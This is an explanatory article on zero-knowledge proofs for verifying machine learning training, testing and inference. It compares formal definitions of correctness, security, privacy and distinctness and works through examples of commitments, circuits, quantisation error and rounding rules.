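# Zero-knowledge proofs for verifiable machine learning: what correctness, security, privacy and distinctness mean

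## What does a zero-knowledge proof of a machine learning computation show?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the facts that make it true. For example, a customer could prove to a shop that she is over eighteen without disclosing her date of birth. In machine learning, the method lets a company that has trained, tested or run a model prove that it did the computation as claimed, without sharing the model or any private data. Researchers call this use zkML. Xing, Zhang and colleagues call it ZKP-VML in their survey, *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023, revised 2025). They review 56 schemes and compare them by security properties that they define formally.

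### Why the client cannot just rerun the model

Suppose a client sends an input to a company and gets a prediction back. The client may care which model produced it. An auditor may have certified one model as fair, or as accurate enough for the job, but that certificate is useless to the client if the company secretly answers with a cheaper model. To check the prediction by running the certified model on the same input, the client would need the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights are expensive trade secrets, and that companies will not release them.

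Sometimes the input must stay private too. Xing and colleagues describe a hospital that diagnoses patients with a proprietary model. Before paying a claim, an insurer wants to know that the diagnosis came from that model, but it should see neither the model nor the patient's records. Even a client with access to everything would need the hardware to repeat the computation, and clients often pay the company so that they don't need that hardware.

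Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three resellers that offer access to well-known models through undocumented routes. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with those typical of the model it advertises. One Google model answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint check gives only probabilistic evidence of which model is running, and these figures do not carry over to other resellers or to the official providers.

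A single answer is little evidence of which model produced it. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test for detecting providers that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. In its main experiments, the test uses about 200 answers, and the auditor needs the advertised model's weights to compute how surprising each answer would be from that model. The test catches most substitutes, but its detection rate depends on the settings. When an older release of the advertised model, served from its developer's own platform, wrote a quarter of the answers, the test detected the substitution in 78% of simulated audits with short answers and fixed sampling settings, but in only 7% with longer answers and the provider's default settings. The verdict applies to the batch, so the client still cannot tell whether a particular answer came from the advertised model.

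Even if the company released its weights, an honest rerun could produce a different number, because chips round intermediate results and add them up in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of multiplying two short lists of numbers, where the exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0. According to *DiFR* (2025), a verifier can rerun the model and demand exact equality if the model, software and device are held fixed and the routines always add in the same order. Badash and colleagues built a system that reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, provided the auditor knows which GPU the company used. Both methods still require the weights, so secrecy, more than rounding, rules out the rerun.

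### Statement, witness, relation, commitment

In zkML, the company is usually the *prover*, which runs the computation and makes the proof, and the client is the *verifier*, which checks it. The *statement* is the public claim, the *witness* is the set of secret values that make the claim true, and the *relation* is the rule that determines which public and secret values fit together. For the customer in the shop, the statement is that she is an adult, the witness is her certified date of birth, and the relation is that this date is at least eighteen years ago. Usage varies slightly. ZKProof (2022), an initiative that writes reference material for the field, calls the public values the "instance" and uses "statement" for the claim about them, while Xing and colleagues use "statement" for the public values themselves.

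Any zero-knowledge proof system must have three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover cannot get the verifier to accept it, except with negligible probability.
- Zero-knowledge: the verifier learns nothing from the proof beyond the fact that the statement is true.

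zkML needs one more tool, the *commitment*, a short public value that fixes secret data without revealing it. ZKProof compares it to an envelope. The company cannot change what it has sealed inside (the commitment is *binding*), and nobody else can read it (the commitment is *hiding*). In symbols, C = Comm(v, r), where v is the secret value and r is a random number. Without r, an outsider could guess v, compute the commitment and see whether it matched.

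### A model with three weights

Suppose the company's model predicts y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3. The company announces the general form y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and publishes a commitment C to its three weights. A client sends the input (4, 5) and receives the output 6.

- Public: the general form, the commitment C, the input (4, 5) and the output 6.
- Secret: the weights w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 3, and the random number r.
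- Relation: C = Comm((w₁, w₂, b), r), and 4w₁ + 5w₂ + b = 6.

The statement, in words, is that the model inside C gives 6 on the input (4, 5).

Without the first half of the relation, which ties the weights to the commitment C, the company would only have to know *some* weights with 4w₁ + 5w₂ + b = 6. It could use (0, 0, 6), which gives 6 for every input, and it could justify any other answer in a similar way. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces inference with a relation like this, with secret weights and no commitment, though the circuits it describes later add a hash of the weights as a public value. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes the commitment in the definition itself, so the verifier checks the output "of the model committed". The client also needs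 some reason to think that C commits to the right model. For example, an auditor who has examined the model could publish C along with the certificate before any query arrives.

How can a client check an equation in numbers that it cannot see? For this model a short, classical kind of proof is enough. Let C consist of three Pedersen commitments, one for each weight. A Pedersen commitment has the form Comm(v, r) = gᵛhʳ, where g and h are public elements of a group in which nobody can work out which power of h equals g. Multiplying two such commitments adds the values inside them. The proof then runs as follows:

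1. The client raises the commitment to w₁ to the 4th power and the commitment to w₂ to the 5th, and multiplies both by the commitment to b. The result contains g to the power 4w₁ + 5w₂ + b, times hˢ, where s combines the three random numbers in the same way.
2. The client divides by g⁶. If the output really is 6, every power of g cancels and a value D = hˢ remains.
3. The company picks a fresh random number k and sends T = hᵏ.
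4. The client replies with a random number c.
5. The company returns z = k + cs, and the client accepts if hᶻ = T·Dᶜ.

The number k masks s, so z reveals nothing about s. If the company had claimed an output of 7, a factor of g⁻¹ would have remained after step 2, and the company could have answered at most one of the client's possible challenges, unless it knew how to write g as a power of h. In the full proof, the company also shows that it knows what is inside the three commitments. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2025) specifies this family of proofs for linear relations and includes Pedersen commitments among its examples. The client could already write down 4w₁ + 5w₂ + b = 6 when it received the answer, and the proof assures it that the weights in that equation are the committed ones.

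### From an equation to a circuit

The example is easy because the client knows the inputs, and each secret weight is only multiplied by a known number. In a neural network, the output of one layer is secret and is multiplied by the secret weights of the next, so the company has to prove millions of products of secret numbers. Developers therefore write the whole computation as an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications over a finite field. The field is often the integers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. With p = 101, the weight −1 becomes 100, and the model's output on (4, 5) is 2·4 + 100·5 + 3 = 511, which leaves a remainder of 6. Real systems use far larger primes.

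Machine learning does not fit this format easily. Weights are usually fractions, so developers first convert them to scaled integers, a step called quantisation. Networks also apply non-linear functions that a few additions and multiplications cannot reproduce, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sanjaya and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which the prover adds helper values to the witness, such as one that indicates whether a number is negative, and the circuit includes constraints that only the right helper values satisfy.

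Once the circuit exists, a general-purpose proof system produces and checks the proof, using what Peng and colleagues describe as three algorithms. The first, key generation, takes the circuit and produces a proving key and a verification key. The prover runs the second on the proving key, the public values and the witness to produce a proof. The verifier runs the third on the verification key, the public values and the proof, and gets "accept" or "reject". The third algorithm does not take the witness as input, so a client without the weights can run it. Verification also usually takes much less computation than proving, so the client does not need the company's hardware.

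### Training, testing and inference

Inference, which uses a trained model to make a prediction, is only one of the computations a client may want to check. Peng and colleagues distinguish three tasks, each with different public and secret values.

| Task | Public | Secret | Statement proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training procedure, commitment to the training data, commitment to the resulting weights | Training data, weights | The declared procedure, run on the committed data, produced the committed weights. |
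| Testing | Test set, commitment to the weights, score | Weights | The committed model achieves this score on this test set. |
| Inference | Commitment to the weights, input, output | Weights | The committed model gives this output on this input. |

For the three-weight model, a public test set might hold three cases: (4, 5) with the right answer 6, (1, 1) with the right answer 4, and (0, 2) with the right answer 2. The model returns 6, 4 and 1. A proof of testing would show that the model inside C gets two out of three right, while keeping the weights secret.

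A proof of training concerns how the model was produced. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with a popular kind of decision-tree model called XGBoost, states the claim as an equation in which the model equals the output of the training algorithm on the dataset. Whoever makes the proof must know a dataset and a model that satisfy the equation. Xing and colleagues give the example of several banks that jointly train a model to detect money laundering, each on its own customers' records. The government that coordinates them wants evidence that every bank did its share of the training. The banks cannot show their records, but each can commit to them and prove that its contribution came from running the agreed procedure on those records. Training is the hardest of the three tasks to prove because it includes the forward computation of inference and also requires calculating gradients and updating weights,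 over many rounds.

The three kinds of proof address different concerns. A proof of inference can be valid even if the model is useless, and a proof of training can be valid even if the data is useless. A company could also prove a good test score for one model and then serve predictions from another, and every proof would still be valid. The client can detect this only by checking that the commitment C is the same in the proof of testing and the proof of inference.

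### Other techniques, and the price

Trusted hardware can also provide evidence of a computation by signing an attestation that it ran the client's code. The client then has to trust the chip maker and trust that nobody has broken the chip, which *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) shows to be a real concern. Homomorphic encryption lets a company compute on data it cannot read, but by itself it gives the client no evidence that the company did the right computation. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to limit what a result reveals about any one person in a dataset, and it does not check the computation either.

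Of these, trusted hardware is the strongest competitor because it adds little to the running time, while zero-knowledge proofs add a great deal. Sanjaya and colleagues timed zkGPT, an earlier system for language models, on a 192-core machine. It took 94.55 milliseconds to produce a response and 147.7 seconds to prove it, about 1,560 times as long. Their own system splits the proof across many processors, which cut proving time by a factor of up to 6.84 on GPT-2, a model that was small even by 2020 standards. The overhead remains prohibitive for the largest models, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no zkML product at any of the four vendors it examined.

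## Where do the four properties come from?

The terms correctness, security and privacy come from earlier research on outsourced computation, in which a client with a weak computer has a stronger one do a calculation and wants to know that the answer is right. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno formally defined the problem in 2010. Xing and colleagues modelled their definition of zkML on that one, and added distinctness in the 2025 revision of their survey. The 2010 definition assumes that the client supplies all the data, but in zkML the prover usually has secrets of its own, which changes what some of the older terms mean.

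### Outsourced computation in 2010

In the 2010 model, a client wants to evaluate a function F on many inputs and hires a worker, such as a cloud provider, to do it. The definition has four algorithms, and Fiore (2024) still uses their names in slides on the subject:

1. KeyGen: the client prepares F for outsourcing. This produces a public key for the worker and a secret key for the client.
2. ProbGen (short for "problem generation"): the client encodes an input x for the worker and keeps a second value for checking the answer.
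3. Compute: the worker evaluates F on the encoded input and returns an encoded output.
4. Verify: the client checks the encoded output and either recovers F(x) or rejects.

Correctness means that the client accepts and recovers F(x) if both sides follow the algorithms. Security concerns a worker that cheats, and *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) describes the goal as making it infeasible for the worker to get any result other than F(x) accepted. Privacy means that the worker learns nothing about the client's data. Efficiency means that the client spends less time encoding an input and checking the answer than it would spend computing F(x). The time spent on KeyGen does not count, because the client runs it only once for many inputs. These terms became common in the field. For example, PRISMACLOUD's *Overview of Verifiable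 Computing Techniques Providing Private and Public Verification* lists security, privacy and efficiency as the properties of such schemes.

*Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation*, by Choi, Katz and colleagues, explains the original way for a weak client to catch a cheating worker without redoing the calculation. The client turns the calculation, F, into a *garbled circuit*, a scrambled version in which each wire has two random keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To evaluate F on an input x, the client sends only the keys that match the bits of x. The worker runs the circuit and returns one key for each output wire. The client knows both keys for every output wire, so it can read off the result. To pass off a wrong result, the worker would need the other key for at least one output wire, and running the circuit does not reveal it.

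A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, because the keys for a second input would give the worker both keys for some wires. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno therefore had the client encrypt the input keys with fully homomorphic encryption, using a new encryption key for each input. The worker runs the circuit on the encrypted keys without being able to read them. The garbled circuit provides the evidence of correct work that homomorphic encryption lacks. The scheme also keeps the client's input and output private with no extra step, since the worker never sees either in readable form.

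The security guarantee in the 2010 definition assumes that the worker never learns which answers the client rejects, because a worker that can send malformed answers and see which ones are rejected may learn enough to cheat. Choi and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a client could stop dealing with a worker after a single faulty answer. They also report that other researchers found a gap in the original security proof when an attacker picks the inputs after seeing the encoded function. Closing the gap requires an extra assumption about garbled circuits.

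In this scheme, only the client can check an answer, because Verify requires the client's secret key. Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan later removed this restriction. In their example, a doctor does the computationally heavy preparation once and publishes a key. Lab assistants can then send their own inputs to the cloud and check the results without involving the doctor. Many zkML schemes have this feature too, which would let a hospital make one proof about a diagnosis that both the patient and the insurer can check.

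### When the prover has secrets

Privacy in the 2010 model means hiding the client's input from the worker. Fiore defines it through a game in which the worker chooses two inputs, say (4, 5) and (1, 1). The client picks one at random and sends it in encoded form, and the worker guesses which one it received. The scheme is private if no efficient worker can guess correctly with a probability noticeably above one half.

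In zkML, privacy usually protects the prover from the client. If a client outsourced the three-weight model's calculation on the input (4, 5) under the 2010 definition, the worker should learn neither the input nor the answer, 6. In the zkML version, the company sees both, but the weights must stay hidden from the client. The company's proof would therefore fail the 2010 test of privacy, although it reveals nothing about the weights.

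A single word like "privacy" is even less informative when there are more than two parties. Choi and colleagues extended the 2010 model to several clients that pool their inputs, such as sensors in a network. They needed two definitions of privacy, one for protecting the inputs from the server and one for protecting them from the client that receives the result.

Choi and colleagues also found that security is harder to define with several clients. When there is only one client, its choice of x determines F(x). With several, a cheating server could pretend to be one of them, or combine one client's first input with another client's second input. It could then evaluate F correctly on data that nobody had meant to combine. To prevent this, they assume that the clients know one another's public keys and count how many times they have used the server.

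zkML has a similar problem because the prover supplies part of the input. "Any result other than F(x)" is a clear description of cheating only if x is fixed. When x includes a company's secret weights or a bank's private records, a dishonest prover could choose them after seeing what result it would like to get. A commitment made beforehand prevents this.

Efficiency also matters differently in zkML, because a client often cannot do the computation itself, so even a slow check may be worth having. Xing and colleagues treat efficiency as a challenge for designers rather than a property that defines a scheme. They put the time needed in 2023 to prove one run of VGG16, an image-recognition network, at ten years with a widely used general-purpose proof system, and the keys would have taken up more than 1,000 terabytes.

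### The 2023 definition

The survey first appeared in October 2023 as *Zero-knowledge Proof Meets Machine Learning in Verifiability*. Its definition of zkML has six algorithms. In the example of the banks that train a model to detect money laundering, they work like this:

1. Setup takes a description of the training task and produces a proving key, a verification key and a secret value called a trapdoor.
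2. Commit produces the bank's commitment to its customers' records.
3. Execute trains the model and outputs the result, such as the new weights.
4. Prove produces a proof that the training went as agreed.
5. Verify takes the verification key, the proof, the commitment, the result and any data that the government supplied. It returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".
6. Sim uses the trapdoor to produce a proof without the bank's records.

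Setup, Execute and Verify correspond to KeyGen, Compute and Verify in the 2010 model. Prove and Sim come from the standard definition of a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, in which the prover sends a single message. ProbGen has no counterpart because the client does not need to disguise its input.

Sim is used to define zero-knowledge, and no one runs it in practice. If someone who has never seen the bank's records can produce proofs that look just like the bank's, then the bank's proofs can contain no information about those records. No one should keep the trapdoor, since its holder could forge proofs.

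The 2023 version takes its main properties, completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge, from the theory of zero-knowledge proofs. Xing and colleagues call a scheme "verifiable" if it is complete and sound. They add *auditability*, which means that the verifier can confirm that the prover used the data it had committed to. Without it, they write, verification would "focus solely on the effort expended". A bank could invent customer records, train on them as agreed and give the government a valid proof that it had done the work, even though the result would be worthless.

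They say auditability should be a basic property of every scheme, as important as verifiability. They list it separately because a few published schemes check the computation but not where the data came from.

Their definition of soundness does not quite cover this. It rules out a prover that gets the verifier to accept a result that differs from the honest one. If the company answered the query (4, 5) with the weights (0, 0, 6) instead of its committed ones, the output would still be the honest 6, so the swap would violate auditability but not soundness.

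### The 2025 revision

In the 2025 revision, Xing and colleagues cut the algorithms to Setup, Execute, Prove and Verify. They also let Verify return any number from 0 to 1. They replaced the vocabulary of zero-knowledge proofs with the older words from outsourced computation, and added distinctness:

- Correctness: the verifier accepts the result of an honest prover.
- Security: a cheating prover cannot get a different result accepted, except with negligible probability.
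- Privacy: nobody can infer the prover's private data from anything exchanged during the task.
- Distinctness: the verifier can tell how good a valid result is, for example by its accuracy.

The table compares these terms with those of the two earlier definitions.

| | 2010 model | Survey, 2023 | Survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | KeyGen, ProbGen, Compute, Verify | Setup, Commit, Execute, Prove, Verify, Sim | Setup, Execute, Prove, Verify |
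| Verify returns | The result or a rejection | 0 or 1 | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| Honest results pass | Correctness | Completeness | Correctness |
| Wrong results fail | Security | Soundness | Security |
| Private data stay hidden | Privacy (client's data, from the worker) | Zero-knowledge (prover's data, from the client) | Privacy (prover's data) |
| The prover used the committed data | Not needed, since the client supplies the input | Auditability | No separate property |
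| Valid results get a grade | No such property | No such property | Distinctness |
| Checking takes less time than computing | Efficiency | No such property | No such property |

Returning to the older words has a drawback, because "correctness" also has an everyday meaning. Xing and colleagues themselves often write that a scheme proves the "correctness" of a computation, meaning that the prover did it properly. As a formal property, correctness covers only honest provers, and security is the property that stops a wrong result.

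Removing Commit matters more than the change in wording. Xing and colleagues still describe the purpose of a scheme as showing that the result follows from the "promised input", but none of the four algorithms produces a commitment to that input. A designer can restore the commitment by making it one of the public values, as in the relation for the three-weight model. But auditability is no longer a named property, so even when a scheme has all four properties, readers should still check whether it ties the proof to data that the prover fixed in advance.

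Removing Sim took away the usual way to define zero-knowledge, but the 2023 formula by Xing and colleagues was already too weak, because it only required the verifier to accept simulated proofs as often as real ones. Suppose the company attached its three weights, in plain numbers, to every proof, and the Verify algorithm ignored them. Verify would still accept real and simulated proofs equally often, so the formula would hold even though the client could read the weights. A sound definition requires that nobody can tell real and simulated proofs apart.

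Privacy, which replaced zero-knowledge in 2025, is also a broader property. Zero-knowledge concerns what the proof reveals. Xing and colleagues now also consider what an attacker could learn about the training data from the trained model, even if the proof reveals nothing about that data.

The graded Verify addresses a problem that the 2010 model did not have. An outsourced multiplication has one right answer, so the client only needs to accept or reject the result. In machine learning, two valid results can differ greatly in quality. Suppose two banks run the agreed training procedure on their own records, and one bank's records are full of wrong labels. Both banks can produce valid proofs, and Verify returns 1 for each under the 2023 definition, although one contribution is much less useful. Xing and colleagues point out that a bank could deliberately degrade the joint model with valid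 but low-quality training. A Verify algorithm that returned each model's accuracy on a test set might give 0.9 for one bank and 0.6 for the other.

Some earlier schemes could already prove how accurate a model is. The 2023 version covers several, including ZEN, which converts neural networks into circuits for proofs of both accuracy and inference. These schemes usually put the accuracy in the statement being proved, for example that the committed model gets two out of three test cases right, and the verifier only accepts or rejects that statement. The 2025 definition moves the grade into the output of Verify.

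## What does correctness guarantee?

In the formal definition by Xing and colleagues, correctness means that an honest prover's result always passes the check. They write it as a probability:

Pr[ (PK, VK) ← Setup(T, λ); R ← Execute(T, D); π ← Prove(PK, D, R) : Verify(VK, π, D_pub, R) > 0 ] = 1

The formula means that an honest run ends in acceptance with probability 1. The part before the colon describes that run, where T is the task, D the data, R the result and π the proof. PK and VK are the proving and verification keys, and λ is a security parameter, which sets how hard the scheme should be to break. After the colon, D_pub is the public part of the data. Verify may return a grade, so any value above 0 counts as acceptance.

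Correctness, also called completeness, protects the prover. If a hospital runs the agreed model on a patient's records and proves it properly, the insurer's check will pass. Correctness does not protect the insurer, because a Verify algorithm that accepted everything without reading the proof would still satisfy the formula.

The formula requires slightly more than a complete proof system. Correctness covers whatever Execute returns, but completeness covers only true statements, so Execute's results must also satisfy the relation. They may not if a company answers clients with its ordinary software and then tries to prove a slightly different calculation.

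### The other meaning of the word

Many papers, and the survey in places, use "correctness" for the opposite guarantee, that an accepted result is right. For example, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs that a company adjusted a language model as declared, and describes such protocols as certifying "update correctness".

Other papers avoid the word "correctness". Wang's (2026) paper on *NanoZK*, a proof system for language models, uses "integrity" for the guarantee that a wrong output will be accepted with only negligible probability, and "completeness" for the guarantee to honest provers. When a paper does use "correctness", readers can usually tell which guarantee it means by checking whether the definition includes an adversary, which the survey's formula does not.

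### Correct relative to what?

A result is correct only relative to a reference calculation, which in zkML is the circuit. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that a valid proof certifies the relation that the developers encoded. The provers that Xia, Xu and Wang measured came from developers who had first converted each model to integers or fixed-point numbers. The proofs therefore do not cover the original model, which uses floating-point numbers (a computer's version of scientific notation).

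Suppose a lender's model multiplies an applicant's figure, 1.5, by a weight of 0.37, and approves the loan if the product exceeds 0.556. The exact product is 0.555, so the model rejects the applicant. To build a circuit with 8 fractional bits, the lender multiplies each number by 256 and rounds. The weight becomes 95 (0.37 × 256 = 94.72) and the applicant's figure becomes 384. The circuit computes 95 × 384 = 36,480. Dividing by 256² gives about 0.5566, which is above the threshold, so the circuit approves the loan. The lender can honestly produce a valid proof of a decision that its original model would not have made. With 16 fractional bits, the product would be about 0.55499 and the decisions would agree.

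The rounding rule can also change the decision. Multiplying two scaled numbers squares the scale, so circuits usually divide the product by 256 to return to the original scale. Here, 36,480/256 = 142.5, and the threshold at this scale is 142. The circuit approves if it rounds halves up to 143, but rejects if it rounds down to 142.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, gives a way to enforce one rule. The prover supplies the rounded value c as a helper value, and the circuit checks that

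0 ≤ a + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏc < 2ᵏ

where a is the number to round and 2ᵏ is the divisor. With a = 36,480 and k = 8, the value c = 143 makes the middle expression 0, which passes. The value c = 142 makes it 256, which fails. The only acceptable answer is 143.

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, define how far an integer model strays from the original. Their fidelity error is

δ = E[d(M(x), M_Q(x))]

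where M is the original model, M_Q is the integer version, d is some measure of the difference between two outputs, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of inputs x. A low average still allows large differences on individual inputs, and an applicant close to a threshold could be one of them. This also affects certificates. An auditor who has tested the original model for fairness should repeat the tests on the integer version, since that is the one the proofs concern.

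### Functions that a circuit cannot compute directly

Besides rounding the weights, developers converting a neural network have to handle its non-linear functions, such as exponentials and square roots. They can do this in several ways.

One approach is to replace the function with a polynomial that stays close to it over a certain range. A circuit can compute a polynomial directly, but a low-degree one may fit badly, and a higher degree needs more multiplications. Wang tried a degree-7 polynomial on three small language models, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 106% to 136%. The test was deliberately naive. Wang cites losses of 0.05% to 0.5% for systems whose developers tuned the polynomial and its range together.

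Bit decomposition computes ReLU without approximation, so it adds no error to the integer model. The prover supplies the binary digits of a number as helper values. The circuit checks that each digit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the digits, multiplied by their place values, add up to the number. One digit gives the sign, which determines whether the output is the number itself or zero. This method takes many constraints for each value. Xing and colleagues report that the number of multiplications grows with the number of bits in the field's prime.

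The third option is for the developers to publish a lookup table of inputs and outputs. The prover then shows that every pair it used appears in the table. The error depends on how finely the table divides the range of inputs. Wang used tables with 65,536 (2¹⁶) entries, and the average relative error for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, was 0.026%. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01% on all three models. According to Wang, the networks' structure absorbs such small errors.

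That result does not carry over to larger models. When Yoon and colleagues simulated tables of the same size on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, perplexity rose roughly 1,500-fold. They traced the failure to the inverse square root in RMSNorm, a step that rescales a layer's values by their typical size. At one point in the model, the inputs to this function ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so the table's entries were almost exactly 1 apart. Most of the inputs were much smaller than 1, and 66% landed on the entry for zero.

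A table with 2²⁴ entries for this function alone brought perplexity back to within 0.2% of its earlier level, but it takes up 64 MiB instead of 256 KiB. Using tables this large everywhere would make proving much slower. On GPT-2 Small, 24-bit tables for two other functions raised the total proving time from 103 to 266 seconds. Going down from 16 bits to 8 saved almost no time, because the 16-bit tables accounted for only a small part of the proving time.

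### How much accuracy do models lose?

The table lists some measured losses. Yoon and colleagues measured theirs against a version of each model that already used 16-bit weights and activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) but computed non-linear functions exactly.

| Source | Model | Conversion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | GPT-2, GPT-2-Medium, TinyLLaMA | 16-bit tables | Perplexity changes by less than 0.01% |
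| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16-bit tables | Perplexity rises about 1,500-fold |
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16-bit tables, with a 24-bit table for RMSNorm | Perplexity changes by less than 0.2% |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Whole model in integers | Perplexity rises 8.3%; score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, falls from 83.2% to 81.8% |

Solberg's figures are the most informative about a complete system, because they cover every step from the prompt to the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). The integer model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. A long reply will therefore probably differ from the original model's somewhere, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models with public weights, but a system that hid the weights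 would have the same rounding problems.

Some of this loss is normal in commercial use, where companies often round models to 8 bits to make them cheaper to run. Solberg tested two such methods on the same model, and they matched the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions. Making the model provable reduced agreement with the original more than ordinary rounding did. Solberg also reports that the integer model in FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic, chose a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text.

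How a developer rounds seems to matter as much as the number of bits. Yoon and colleagues found that 8-bit weights did little harm, but that 8-bit activations raised perplexity more than tenfold in most of their models. They recommend at least 12 or 14 bits. Sable uses 8-bit activations in its matrix multiplications and loses far less. One likely reason is that Yoon and colleagues fixed a single scale in advance for each array of activations, so a few extreme values could leave little precision for the rest. Solberg chooses a new scale for every row, and first applies a rotation that spreads extreme values across the row. The circuit must then check each choice of scale, which adds to the proof.

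Using more bits would be an easy remedy if the field were large enough. Yoon and colleagues found that proving time for GPT-2 models hardly changed between 8 and 16 bits. But many fast proof systems use primes of about 31 bits, and the product of two numbers wider than 16 bits can exceed such a prime. Developers must then split each number across several field elements, which sharply increases the computation required.

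Proving the floating-point calculation itself would avoid the conversion, but is currently far too slow. For one block of Qwen2.5-14B and a single token, Yoon and colleagues estimate that proving the main matrix multiplications would take 33.9 hours in floating point, compared with a measured 95 seconds in integers. At that rate, all 48 blocks of the model would take about 67 days in floating point. They extrapolated from proofs of small parts of each matrix, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is more than a thousandfold.

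### Which honest result?

A floating-point proof would have the same difficulty as an honest rerun, because the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

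*DiFR* explains that the order of additions in a language model service often depends on how many requests the company processes together, which changes with demand. The order also depends on the chip. *EigenAI* (2026) reports tests of an inference system built to add in a fixed order. Outputs matched bit for bit in every run on the same type of GPU, including runs on different machines, but none matched between two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100.

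This variation in rounding can be reproduced, however. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, examined two widely used inference programs and found that an auditor can reproduce their outputs exactly without making the company slow down its service. The auditor needs the relevant details of how the company ran the model, and the software must avoid certain operations that let parallel additions finish in any order. Cankaya's emulator reproduces language model inference for several Nvidia GPUs in software, so the auditor does not need the same chip. The rounding errors can then serve as evidence of which hardware and software the company used. The auditor still has to rerun the model and therefore needs its weights, but the finding suggests that floating-point inference can have a precise reference result once all the conditions are fixed.

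*TAO* (2025) instead accepts results that fall within a tolerance calculated for each operation, so honest companies with different chips can pass the same check. This makes the guarantee weaker, because any deviation small enough to fit within the tolerance also passes.

Integer circuits remove the problem because adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as nothing overflows. But the company has to use the integer model to answer its clients. If it answers with the floating-point version, some honest replies won't match the circuit's output, and the company won't be able to prove them.

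Two honest runs can also give different replies by design, because language models usually pick each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. Unless the relation fixes these random choices, a company could choose an unlikely reply that suited it and claim it came up by chance. In Solberg's system, the client sends a fresh random number. The seed is a hash of that number, the prompt, the settings and the commitment to the weights, and it determines every random choice. Suppose "yes", "no" and "maybe" have integer weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the seed gives the number 6 on a scale from 0 to 9. The first five numbers belong to "yes" and the next three to "no", so the only correct choice is "no".

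The relation must also specify when a reply ends, or any shortened version of a correct reply would also count as correct. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check the random choices, and it accepts a reply that the company has cut short as a complete one. Because both systems prove "correct" inference, a client comparing the two would have to read their relations to discover this.

### When honest provers fail

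The survey's formula requires success with probability 1, but real systems can fall short. Solberg's integer function has no defined output if certain intermediate values leave their permitted range, so the honest prover has nothing to prove and must abort. Without a safeguard, any prompt that began with one of a handful of rare tokens would have caused an abort. Solberg added limits on the scales to handle those tokens, and the conversion program tries every token in the vocabulary at the start of a prompt and adjusts the model until the values fit. Other inputs can still cause an abort. With public weights, the client can rerun the model to confirm that an abort was genuine, but if the weights were secret, the client could not easily distinguish a genuine abort from a refusal to answer.

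Programming mistakes can have the same effect. Developers often write the computation and the circuit's constraints separately, and the two may not match. *ZKFUZZ* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls a circuit *over-constrained* if it rejects valid runs. (An *under-constrained* circuit accepts false results, which is a matter of security.) Its example is a circuit that halves a whole number x and drops any remainder. The prover supplies the half, y, and the remainder, b = x − 2y. The remainder can be 0 or 1, so the constraints must accept both values of b. If the developer requires b = 0, the circuit rejects the honest values for every odd x, such as y = 1 and b = 1 for x = 3.

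zkML circuits do much the same thing whenever they divide a product by 256 to restore its scale. A similar mistake there would block most honest predictions, but a developer might miss it by testing only with numbers that divide evenly. Takahashi and colleagues cite a real case in RISC Zero, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran properly, which rejected valid runs because of an over-constrained circuit. They also warn that such bugs can arise in halo2, the framework that NanoZK uses. Their own tool searches for them by running the program on many inputs and looking for valid runs that the constraints reject.

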